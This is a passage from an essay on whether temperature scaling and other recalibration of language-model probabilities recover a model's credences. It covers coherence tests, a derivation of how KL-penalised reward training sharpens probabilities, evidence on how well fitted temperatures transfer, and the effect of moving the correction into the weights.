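The same difficulty arises when the list of options changes. Suppose a model gives candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 2 these become 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. If the analyst instead lists only "A" and "someone else", both stay at 0.5. A's corrected probability therefore depends on the list, even though the model's original probability for A is the same on both. Dividing the alternatives more finely lowers A's corrected probability further. If A starts at 0.5 and n equally likely rivals share the rest, A's probability at T = 2 becomes 1/(1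 + √n), which is 0.33 with four rivals and 0.09 with a hundred.

The analyst can remove the inconsistency by choosing one list, applying the temperature to it, and calculating every other probability by addition. "Someone else" then has a probability of 0.585 whenever the question comes up. The corrected numbers are all coherent, so the theorem doesn't rule out someone holding them. But the raw probabilities give no reason to prefer one list over another. Defending the internal reading would also require a reason to think the distortion inside the model operated on the same list.

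A printed exam question has an obvious list of answers. For an open question, the closest equivalent is the set of all texts the model could write, so an answer's corrected probability depends on how many ways it can be worded. Suppose one answer has a single wording with probability 0.5, and another has two wordings with probability 0.25 each. The answers are equally likely, but at T = 2 they get 0.414 and 0.586, because the correction favours the answer with more wordings.

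### Tempering one token at a time

In practice, software applies the temperature separately at each step, because applying it to whole texts would require a sum over every possible sequence of tokens, as Mattei and Loureiro explain. They call this shortcut "myopic", and it can reverse which of two complete answers is more probable.

Suppose a model can give one answer in a single token with probability 0.40. With probability 0.60 it starts with a different token, and then it continues in one of two ways, with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30. Its most probable answer therefore has probability 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42.

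| Answer | Raw | T = 2, whole answers | T = 2, each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.40 | 0.371 | 0.450 |
| Two tokens, likelier ending | 0.42 | 0.380 | 0.333 |
| Two tokens, other ending | 0.18 | 0.249 | 0.218 |

When the analyst tempers each token, the two-token answer loses probability at both steps and drops well below the one-token answer. If the recalibrated numbers were the model's credences, the model would have had clearly more credence in the one-token answer even though it originally gave that answer less probability.

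Mattei and Loureiro also show that raising the temperature in this way can make a model's output less uncertain overall. In their example, the first token is split 51% to 49% between two options. The more likely option leads to another nearly even split, while the other leads to a continuation that is 99% certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.33 makes the model take the uncertain branch less often, so its total entropy falls from 1.077 to 1.058. The effect is small, and they leave open whether it matters for real language models.

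Temperature scaling can still be useful. In *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found that a single temperature, applied appropriately, improved the calibration of confidence in an answer's meaning, as opposed to its tokens. Average accuracy can improve even if the order of particular answers changes.

Some researchers object to treating token probabilities as degrees of belief. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, give the example of a small model completing the phrase "A computer is not an". The model gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, even though the resulting sentence is true, because dozens of other words would work as well. They therefore raise each token's odds by an amount that depends on how spread out the plausible continuations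 are. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that different stages of training and different uses call for conflicting output distributions, and recommend having models include probabilities explicitly in their answers. If they are right, the softmax output may not be a distorted credence, and it would be wrong to think of recalibration as reversing a distortion.

### How an ordering can fix the numbers

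A corrected number might express the same opinion as the raw one, but on a different scale. Measurement theory, which studies when numbers represent a quantity and how arbitrary the choice of numbers is, limits this idea.

Imagine a lottery with 1,000 tickets that a person considers equally likely to win. Additivity requires her to give each ticket a probability of 1/1,000. If she considers rain more likely than a win for someone holding 812 tickets, but less likely than a win for someone holding 813, these comparisons place her credence in rain between 0.812 and 0.813, even if she never states a number. A larger lottery would narrow this range.

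The statistician Leonard Savage and others built theories on this idea, in which a sufficiently rich ordering of events by confidence, or of bets on those events, agrees with only one probability distribution. Under such a theory, 0.95 and 0.813 can't express the same opinion about rain, because only a person with the higher credence is more confident of rain than of a win for somebody holding 900 of 1,000 lottery tickets.

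Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, objected that rationality doesn't require the ordering to be rich. Savage had defended the richness assumption by imagining a coin that a person believes would be fair over any number of tosses. Suppes thought it unrealistic that comparing the risk with sequences of coin tosses would help a patient decide whether to have major surgery, and he did not think her irrational for leaving the tosses out. Without a rich supply of events, an ordering may agree with many probability distributions. Suppes proposed measuring belief inexactly, with upper and lower probabilities.

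The raw and recalibrated numbers can then both fit. Suppose a model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the analyst applies a temperature of 2 to the list:

| Event | Raw | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| A or C | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| B or C | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both columns are coherent and put all the events in the same order. If the model's opinion consisted only of this ordering, the two columns would be equally good candidates for its credences. A lottery with ten tickets would distinguish them, because a model with a credence of 0.80 in A is more confident of A than that someone holding seven tickets will win, while a model with a credence of 0.59 is less confident.

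Even without a lottery, the agreement depends on the example. Raw probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C become 0.473, 0.334 and 0.193 after correction, so A goes from more likely than "B or C" to less likely. The softmax preserves the order of single options but can change the order of combinations.

### If only the ordering is real

The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that even a rich ordering doesn't establish that a person's degrees of belief are probabilities. Suppose someone chooses between bets as if she had probabilities p and maximised her expected gain. We could describe the same choices equally well with numbers from 1 to 10, obtained by multiplying p by 9 and adding 1, if we also changed the rule for combining these numbers with her gains. According to a view called comparativism, the underlying facts are comparisons, such as being more confident of rain than of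 snow, and the numbers only represent them.

A comparativist could accept 0.366 for each of the four horses by treating the recalibrated numbers as a different scale for the same state, just as decibels are a different scale for sound power. Two identical machines that each produce 60 decibels produce about 63 together, not 120, because decibels don't add the way sound power does. On the recalibrated scale, combining two horses gives 0.5 and combining all four gives 1, under a rule that replaces addition. The theorem of Kadane and Fischhoff doesn't apply, because nobody claims that the new numbers are additive. A raw 0.95 and a recalibrated 0.813 could then describe the same state.

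But this defends a different claim from the analyst's. A comparativist who redescribes 0.95 as 0.813 has to relabel every other event too, including lottery wins. The chance of winning with 813 tickets out of 1,000 becomes 0.676 on the new scale, so the model is still more confident of its answer than of winning with those tickets, and it is as overconfident as before. The analyst leaves the lottery's chances alone and wants people to treat the answer as exactly as likely as a win with 813 tickets.

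Comparativism helps the internal reading more if the model never compares its answers with known chances. The model's opinion might then be no more precise than the ordering of A, B and C in the table, and 0.813 would fit it as well as 0.95 does. But the correction would not have revealed a credence of 0.813, because the model would have no exact credence.

### Tests of coherence on language models

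The argument of Kadane and Fischhoff turns on whether the raw numbers are coherent, and researchers have tested this directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 to state probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

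P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The totals weren't zero. They were larger when a sum had more added terms than subtracted ones, a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. Moving every probability part of the way towards 50%, as the Bayesian sampler does, would produce this pattern. Larger models had totals closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

If coherent credences underlie these answers, a map that depends only on the number could recover them on average, though a temperature above 1 could not. The theorem leaves this case open. Zhu and Griffiths also point out that always answering 0.5 would produce similar deviations, so the pattern alone doesn't show that coherent credences exist.

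Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, examined token probabilities as well as stated ones. They took 160 texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For instance, a first sentence might entail a second, contradict it, or do neither. For every label X, they asked separately whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. They put these questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its reasoning mode off. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text and was trained for calibrated decisions.

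| | Qwen, token probability of "yes" | Qwen, stated probability | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 1 and P(X) + P(not X) | 0.293 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| Pairs with both below 0.5 (of 480) | 196 | 10 | 1 |
| Pairs with both above 0.5 (of 480) | 4 | 47 | 31 |
| Average sum over the three labels | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.14 |

The internal approach could explain the 0.71 in the last row, but not Qwen's totals for a claim and its negation. A model that had coherent credences and doubled their log-odds would report three equal chances as 0.20 each, for a total of 0.60. It would still give a claim and its negation a total of 1, and Qwen often didn't. In 196 pairs, Qwen gave less than 0.5 to both "the label is X" and "the label is not X". No temperature can make these pairs total 1, because changing the temperature never moves a probability across 0.5.

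Platt scaling could, by shifting all the answers towards "yes", but different labels would need different shifts. For the label "entailment", Qwen gave an average of 0.11 to the claim and 0.42 to its negation, while the average gap for "contradiction" and for one of the other labels was only about 0.11. Qwen also distinguished between two descriptions of the same event. Its probabilities for "not X" and for "one of the other two" differed by 0.106 on average, and any strictly increasing map would keep them apart. (For many of the questions with "or", a good part of the probability went to tokens other than "yes" and "no", which accounts for some of the incoherence but not most of it.)

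So the exception that Kadane and Fischhoff describe applies to these token probabilities, because they aren't coherent, but a single recalibration map wouldn't turn them into anyone's coherent credences. Li and colleagues attribute part of the incoherence to how they read the probabilities, since the same model erred in opposite directions when it answered with a token and when it stated a number. They tested only one language model, and they cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for claims and their negations added up to almost exactly 1.

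Models can be incoherent even before post-training. Richardson and colleagues tested pretrained models on negation, mutually exclusive claims and paraphrases, and the models did poorly on all three. Larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones. An analyst who fits a temperature to make an assistant's probabilities match those of its pretrained version shouldn't assume that the pretrained model's probabilities are coherent.

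Results from other tests are mixed. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models from 2025 and 2026 gave a combination of events more probability than one of its parts in only 0% to 10% of cases, but they reversed the expected order on 28% to 33% of items that tested whether a probability moved steadily with a dose. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a confidence measure that, in 31% of cases, broke the rule that a claim must be at least as probable as any claim that entails it. With more sampled answers per question, the measure's calibration improved, but its answers to reworded questions disagreed more. Better calibration is therefore not a sign that a number is getting closer to one settled credence.

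Perhaps we shouldn't expect consistency here. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, and the laws of probability alone don't require reports from different contexts to agree. The model might have one credence in X after reading "X" and another after reading "not X", much as a person's opinion can change with the wording of a question. If so, the model has no single credence in X for the correction to recover.

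The newest models do better when they can reason before they answer. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them short records, such as the past reliability of a news source, and asked in separate calls for the probability of a claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if it was careful or careless. The answers should satisfy

P(claim) = P(careful) · P(claim | careful) + P(careless) · P(claim | careless)

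This test would often detect a uniform exaggeration. Suppose a model has credence 0.5 that the source is careful, and its credence in the claim is 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.3 if it isn't. Its overall credence in the claim is then 0.6. If its outputs double all these log-odds, the output for the claim will be 0.69, while the other outputs will imply 0.57, a gap of 0.52 in log-odds.

Averaged over 90 items, the gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. It was 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. On artificial items that stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055, so none of them seems to exaggerate every probability it states. The larger gaps came from items with only verbal hints, especially when a claim depended on several linked facts. Some gaps appeared or disappeared when Potash reworded the questions,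 but part of the inconsistency persisted across wordings for Haiku and three other models.

These items are close to arithmetic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 wrote 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, so their stated probabilities may be coherent because they calculated them. Their token probabilities before any reasoning could still be as inconsistent as Qwen's. But suppose one of these models is equally coherent on ordinary factual questions, yet only 81% of the claims it rates at 95% are true. A global map can't correct this and keep the numbers coherent. An analyst would have to treat some subjects or kinds of claim differently from others, and the more the correction depends on such distinctions, the less it resembles undoing a habit of exaggeration.

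## How far one temperature undoes post-training

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, is the most likely source of overconfidence that recalibration could undo. Developers of open models often release both versions, so we can compare their probabilities. If post-training only sharpened the pretrained model's probabilities, a single temperature would reverse the change on every question, and the corrected probabilities would be the ones an earlier version of the same network gave.

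### Why next-token training rewards calibration

Pretraining adjusts a network to lower its log loss on the next token of real text. A pretrained model with the record in the running example could cut its loss by about a fifth just by lowering its probability from 0.95 to 0.81. It would be surprising if pretraining didn't make such a simple improvement.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for answers of any length. They group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and take the total probability of the most likely group as the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would lower its loss. Each adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the top answer by an amount that depends only on the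 confidence. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering the top answer's probability on those questions would reduce its loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds whichever of these adjustments are easy for the network to learn. The theorem doesn't show this. Since a model writes one token at a time, an adjustment is easy only if the network can estimate, before the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. They tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, the small ones about as well as the large ones. When the same models wrote out their reasoning first, they were poorly calibrated on mathematics, where a model usually can't predict its answer before working through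 the problem.

The pretrained model's probabilities are worth restoring only for some kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues found another exception when they replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Even their largest pretrained model was biased against choosing it, and calibration became much worse. Perfectly reversing post-training would not correct such errors.

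### What a reward does to the probabilities

Reinforcement learning rewards complete answers instead of penalising log loss. Suppose "yes" has an 81% chance of being right, and a right answer scores 1 point. A model that outputs "yes" 81% of the time and "no" otherwise averages 0.69 points (0.81² + 0.19²), while one that always outputs "yes" averages 0.81. Maximising reward therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards certainty, even when the evidence is uncertain.

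Developers often limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y, r(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. (The starting model has often already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example responses.) Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

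The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀. To find the maximum, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting it into the objective leaves

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π\*(y)]

Z doesn't depend on π, and the remaining sum is a KL divergence, which is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore

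π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

In logarithms, training adds r(y)/β to the log-probability of each answer, whereas a temperature divides all the log-probabilities by the same number. Applying a temperature T to the trained model gives

(1/T) · [ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β] + a constant

This equals ln π₀(y), up to a constant, only if

r(y) = β(T − 1) · ln π₀(y) + c

One temperature can undo post-training exactly on every prompt only if the reward is a linear function of the starting model's log-probability, with the same slope on every prompt. The constant c can differ between prompts because the softmax cancels it. With any other reward, recovering π₀ exactly means subtracting r(y)/β from each log-probability, which requires knowing the reward for every answer.

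### How close a real reward might come

No developer would deliberately choose a reward of this form, but some natural rewards are close to it. The table shows three possible rewards for yes/no questions, assuming that the starting model is calibrated. Each reward is scaled so that training raises a probability of 0.813 to 0.95. The first number in each cell is the probability after training, and the second is that probability after a temperature of 2 is applied.

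| Reward | Started at 0.60 | Started at 0.813 | Started at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the starting log-probability | 0.69, then 0.60 | 0.95, then 0.81 | 0.997, then 0.95 |
| Fixed bonus for the likelier answer | 0.87, then 0.72 | 0.95, then 0.81 | 0.99, then 0.90 |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | 0.71, then 0.61 | 0.95, then 0.81 | 0.99, then 0.93 |

The temperature restores every probability in the top row. With the fixed bonus, it leaves the model overconfident where its probability started at 0.60 and underconfident where its probability started at 0.95.

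The last row assumes that training gives the model no new information about which answers are right. The expected reward is then p for one answer and 1 − p for the other, where p is the first answer's starting probability, so the two differ by 2p − 1. This difference grows almost in proportion to the log-odds while p is near 0.5, and levels off as p approaches 1. Rewarding right answers therefore acts much like a temperature on questions where the model is unsure.

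The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because developers usually want post-training to improve the answers. When it does, restoring π₀ would undo that improvement. Rewards can also depend on things unrelated to π₀, such as tone. A general preference for "yes" adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" on every question, which Platt scaling could undo but a temperature couldn't.

Experiments that compare stages of training give some support to the idea that the reward causes poor calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was not. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and aims at the same optimum as the formula above. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised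 Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. The ECE was already 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning, rose to 0.251 after DPO, and was 0.252 after further reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning uses the log loss, so the theory predicts good calibration only on questions like those in the fine-tuning data, and medical exam questions may be too different.

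### One temperature on three evaluations

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration curves of an RLHF assistant, built from their own pretrained models, by using a temperature of 2.5 on all three evaluations. This fits well with the idea that RLHF simply sharpens the model's probabilities. They call it a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair.

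They also mention a similar finding from an earlier test of gender bias, where RLHF assistants scored very close to a pretrained model run at a lower temperature. This is useful evidence because it compares the two models with each other and needs no answer key.

However, both results are about averages. Suppose the pretrained model gave 0.7 on one group of questions and 0.9 on another group of the same size, and was calibrated on both. If the corrected assistant gives 0.8 on all of them, its calibration curve is perfect, but it hasn't restored either of the original probabilities. An analyst would have to compare the two models question by question to show that a temperature undoes post-training.

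### Temperatures that transfer

The temperature seems to reflect the model if one value works on every task, but seems to reflect the task more if an analyst has to refit it for each one, as the hard–easy effect suggested about people's miscalibration.

In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) measured how well temperatures transfer. They used Llama-2-Chat 7B, an assistant version of Llama 2, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Their method trains a small additional network, called Thermometer, to predict the right temperature for subjects it was not trained on.

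| Correction | Average ECE over 57 subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 0.260 |
| One temperature fitted to the other 56 subjects | 0.119 |
| Temperature predicted by Thermometer | 0.078 |
| Temperature fitted to the subject's own answers | 0.062 |

A temperature fitted on the other subjects gives about 70% of the improvement that refitting does. Most of the miscalibration is therefore common to the 57 subjects, although they share a format and a style of question.

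Thermometer closes most of the remaining gap without using any answers from the new subject. It computes a temperature from the language model's internal representation of each question and averages these temperatures over the subject. The representations must therefore contain some information about how overconfident the model will be. This counts in favour of the internal approach, since it suggests that the analyst isn't supplying everything. But Thermometer needed answers from other subjects to learn how to use that information, and it may only detect material that tends to be difficult. Temperatures predicted from the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. This may be because the predictions were partly about the subjects, or because the three assistants belong to one family and have similar post-training.

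Thermometer's advantage over a shared temperature disappeared, within the margin of error, on a more varied set of 23 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench. On MMLU, giving each question its own predicted temperature worked slightly worse than using the average predicted temperature for the subject. So these results don't show that the method can detect how overconfident the model is on a particular question.

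### Temperatures that do not transfer

A shared temperature does much worse when the tasks have less in common. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four assistants on multiple-choice questions. They fitted one temperature to similar multiple-choice questions and another to Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with written responses.

| Assistant | T from multiple choice | T from Alpaca | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, multiple-choice T | ECE, Alpaca T |
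|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 2.18 | 0.53 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.98 | 1.48 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.44 | 2.00 | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

For Llama-3.1 and Vicuna, the temperature fitted to Alpaca is below 1, so it made these overconfident models even more confident. Two fits gave temperatures of 2.18 and 0.53 for the same weights, a difference that needs explaining if the temperature measures how much post-training exaggerated the model's credences. But the two fits may not measure the same thing. Jin and colleagues don't explain how they scored Alpaca's free-text responses, and a probability for the next word of a paragraph is quite different from a probability for a multiple-choice answer.

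Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, make a related point. Only a few of the tokens in a written response state a fact or an answer, so a temperature fitted to whole responses mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. They fitted one to GPT-4's responses to Alpaca instructions and applied it to Llama-2-Chat 7B on MMLU, where it lowered the ECE only from 0.298 to 0.270. The temperature that Shen and colleagues fitted to other exam subjects was far more effective for the same assistant on the same benchmark. (The two papers average over subjects differently, so their figures aren't exactly comparable.)

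Xie and colleagues therefore let the temperature vary from token to token. They add a layer to the network that reads the model's last internal state and sets a temperature for the next token. Although they fitted this layer only to the Alpaca responses, it lowered the ECE on MMLU to 0.125 and also helped on trivia and trick questions. The rule for choosing temperatures transferred to these tasks, rather than any particular temperature.

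However, much of the gain came from the loss used to train the layer. On MMLU, the ECE was 0.226 with the ordinary log loss and 0.125 with a loss that pulls the probabilities towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary whenever the model's top token differs from the reference response. This loss trains the layer to detect when the model is likely to be wrong. The layer relies on information inside the network, but learning what that information implies takes a whole layer of parameters and a large set of reference responses. The layer therefore does much more than reverse a constant exaggeration. Still, a single temperature is sometimes nearly as good. For the 13-billion-parameter assistant on trivia, it lowered the ECE from 0.150 to 0.065, compared with 0.061 for the added layer.

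Jin and colleagues conclude that no single temperature works generally for many assistants, so they retrain the assistant instead. Their method, CALM, fine-tunes the weights to fit training answers while adjusting a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary to keep the predictions from becoming too certain. On Mistral-7B, this reduced the ECE to 0.082, while a version with one multiplier for all tokens reached only 0.314. They take this gap as evidence that the distortion differs between answer options, which no temperature could correct. But the full version also lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and its ECE varied widely between training runs, averaging 0.149 over three of them. It is hard to describe CALM as restoring the model's original confidence in its answers when it makes so many of them wrong.

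### Prompts and reasoning

The right temperature can change with the prompt, even when the weights and the questions stay the same. People often put worked examples in a prompt to show a model what to do, which is called in-context learning. Kadavath and colleagues found that their pretrained models were better calibrated with five examples in the prompt than with none, so a temperature fitted to one kind of prompt will be wrong for the other. Shen and colleagues cite research on biases that come from the choice and order of the examples. If most of the examples have the answer "yes", the model may lean towards "yes" on the next question. Correcting this would take a different offset for each set of examples.

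A single temperature works less well when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each mathematics problem and measured the model's confidence as the share that reached the most common answer. Assistants that reasoned before answering were underconfident on grade-school problems but overconfident on a set consisting mostly of competition problems. Underconfidence arises when the most common answer is almost always right but many samples give a different one. Lowering confidence everywhere would improve calibration on the competition problems but worsen it on the easier ones.

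It also matters where the analyst applies the temperature. Raising it while the model reasons changes the reasoning, which may change the answer. The analyst can instead sample several responses and flatten the share that each final answer receives. The most common answer then keeps the largest share, but this adjusts a count of samples rather than any probability in the softmax.

### Fitting to the pretrained model

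The analyst can fit the temperature without an answer key by matching the pretrained model's probabilities. In their first attempt, Luo and colleagues ran both versions of a model on unlabelled questions and chose the temperature that minimised the average KL divergence between the pretrained model's probabilities and the post-trained model's rescaled ones. If post-training only sharpened the probabilities, one temperature would reduce this divergence to zero on every question.

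In their experiments the method made the assistants underconfident, because post-training had changed some of the answers. Take a yes/no question where the pretrained model gave "yes" 0.40 and the assistant gives it 0.95. No temperature can take the 0.95 past 0.50, so the best temperature for this question is infinite. A few such questions can make the fitted temperature much too high for all the others. (Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, but with three or more it needs a further condition. If the assistant's two leading options are nearly tied and the pretrained model strongly favours the other one of the two, a finite temperature can fit best.)

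Copying the pretrained model's confidence would be wrong on questions where the assistant gives a different answer. Suppose the assistant changes a fifth of the answers and gets 60% of those right, where the pretrained model got 30%. If it copied confidences that were accurate for the old answers, its average confidence across all questions would be 6 points below its accuracy.

Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only to questions on which the two versions give the same answer. This worked about as well as using labels. For the assistant version of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, it lowered the average ECE on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for a temperature fitted to labelled answers. The labelled sets were small, which put the label-based method at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues also fitted a separate temperature for each subject, so the results don't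 show that a single temperature would have been enough.

This supports the internal approach less strongly than it first appears to. The calculation uses no outcomes, and its only standard is what the same network gave before post-training, but the method also works when another developer's network supplies that standard. OpenAI has not released a pretrained version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used three small open models in its place. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B, 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B.

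These can't be GPT-4o's earlier credences. The small models help because they are fairly well calibrated, so on questions where they agree with GPT-4o, their confidence is a reasonable estimate of how often the shared answer is right. The best calibrated of the three also gave the best result. In effect, the analyst has used a second model's confidence in place of labelled answers. The same explanation could account for the method's success when the pretrained and post-trained models come from one family, so a low ECE doesn't show that the correction recovered the earlier credences. A better test would check whether an assistant's corrected probabilities match those of its own pretrained version, question by question, more closely than they match those of an unrelated model that is equally well calibrated.

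### The pretrained model or the assistant

Even if a temperature restored the pretrained model's probabilities exactly, they might not be the assistant's credences. The pretrained model gave 0.813 and the assistant gives 0.95. Suppose a doctor put the chance of flu at 81% in her notes before a training course, and after it she tells patients with similar symptoms that the chance is 95%. The notes show what she believed then. She still believes it if the course only taught her to sound decisive, but not if it changed her mind.

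The KL penalty keeps the assistant's outputs close to those of the starting model but puts no direct limit on how the network produces them. We therefore can't determine from the penalty whether the assistant contains the same state as before, followed by a step that exaggerates it, or whether the state itself changed. In the first case, 0.813 would be the assistant's credence as well as the pretrained model's. To support that interpretation, an analyst would need evidence from inside the assistant, or from its behavior, that a confidence of about 0.81 is still there.

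Crediting the pretrained model is also difficult, because pretraining rewards predicting text. In the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues, the "right" answer is whatever the data contain. A model that has learned how often people repeat a misconception could therefore be perfectly calibrated about what they will write but badly wrong about the facts. In practice, this may not happen very often. Kadavath and colleagues found that their large pretrained models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, provided the prompt listed the possible answers.

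When post-training has changed which answer is more likely, the corrected probability doesn't match the pretrained model's. In the example where "yes" went from 0.40 to 0.95, a temperature of 2 lowers it only to 0.81. The assistant might have a credence of 0.81 in its new answer, but the pretrained model provides no evidence for this.

The assistant's 0.95 may also reflect a rule for choosing answers rather than a credence, as in the urn example. The formula for the optimum describes such a rule, since it combines the starting model's probability with a reward. If the 0.95 does reflect such a rule, the analyst would be wrong to call the assistant overconfident based on its token probabilities, and dividing the logits by 2 would recover its credence only if the reward happened to have the right form.

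## Whether it matters where the correction sits

An analyst can recalibrate a model by dividing its logits by a temperature, which leaves the network unchanged. He could get exactly the same probabilities by editing the weights, and some networks contain neurons that work much like a temperature. Both facts count against treating the result as at least partly the analyst's just because he made the correction outside the network.

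### The training temperature

Keeling and Street discuss temperature as a problem for inferring a model's credence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In the running example, if the model answers one of the questions 1,000 times, its most probable answer will come up about 950 times at T = 1, 813 times at T = 2 and 997 times at T = 0.5. The user chooses the temperature, so the counts partly reflect that choice. They reason that a model's weights encode its credences, if it has any, and that a factor from outside the model can distort the evidence for them.

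Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature developers used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary. Training repeatedly corrected the model's predictions at that temperature, so the probabilities there are the estimates the model learned. They treat the sampling method the same way. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. With p = 0.9, the model in the example would always give its preferred answer. They recommend p = 1, which keeps every token.

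By this argument, 0.95 is better evidence of the model's credence than 0.813, since a temperature of 2 is the sort of outside factor they warn about. But they don't claim that 0.95 is the credence. They say that even at T = 1, we lack a positive reason to think that an answer's frequency tracks a degree of confidence.

### Moving the correction into the weights

In its last step, a network multiplies its final internal state, a vector h, by an output matrix W. Some models also add a bias b. A temperature then divides the result:

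(Wh + b)/T = (W/T)h + b/T

A developer can therefore divide every entry of W and b by 2 and run the edited model at T = 1. For every token after every text, it will give the same probability as the original model at T = 2. (Some models also use W to read their input. In that case the developer can leave W alone and halve the parameters of the normalisation step just before it.)

The rule about training temperatures is hard to apply to the edited model, because nobody trained its weights at T = 1 and it reproduces the probabilities learned in training only at T = 0.5. If 0.5 counts as its training temperature, the undistorted probability is still 0.95. But suppose another developer trains a network from scratch at T = 1 and arrives at exactly the same weights. The same rule then gives an undistorted probability of 0.813. Two identical files would have different credences, which is hard to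 reconcile with the idea that the weights encode them. Keeling and Street could reply that weights encode a credence only in combination with their history, and some philosophers think that what an internal state represents depends on how it came about. But then nobody could determine a model's credence by inspecting its weights alone.

The original model at T = 2 and the edited model at T = 1 behave identically, so people might conclude that it doesn't matter whether the correction, a factor of 1/2, is stored in a settings file or in the matrix. This fits with functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's states do and not on what they are made of. Keeling and Street describe functionalism as the simplest way to make sense of credences in a machine.

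However, the bookkeeping argument shows only that these two setups have the same credences, if they have any. It doesn't show that the original model had a credence of 0.813 when it ran at T = 1. The argument also applies to any correction. A developer could add layers that reproduce an isotonic regression, or layers that recognise the 200 calibration questions and supply the right answers. These layers would be part of the weights too, but they wouldn't be evidence of what the model thought before they were added.

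It is implausible to draw the opposite conclusion, that the edited model's 0.813 has no bearing on the original because any change to the weights makes a different model. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, and we don't usually think this gives the model new opinions. Halving the output matrix is a bigger change, since it alters the probability of almost every text, but it leaves most of the network unchanged.

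Both conclusions treat the model as a single unit. Given the same text, the original and edited models compute the same internal state h and differ only in the final multiplication. Keeling and Street take credences to be real internal states that help to explain behaviour. If such a state exists somewhere before the final multiplication, both models have it to the same degree, and a probe trained on their activations would give the same reading for both. What matters then is whether the correction comes before or after the credence, not whether it is inside the file. A correction that comes after it can make the report more or less faithful but can't change the credence itself. (In a longer answer, the correction can affect which words the model writes and then reads back, so later internal states may differ.)

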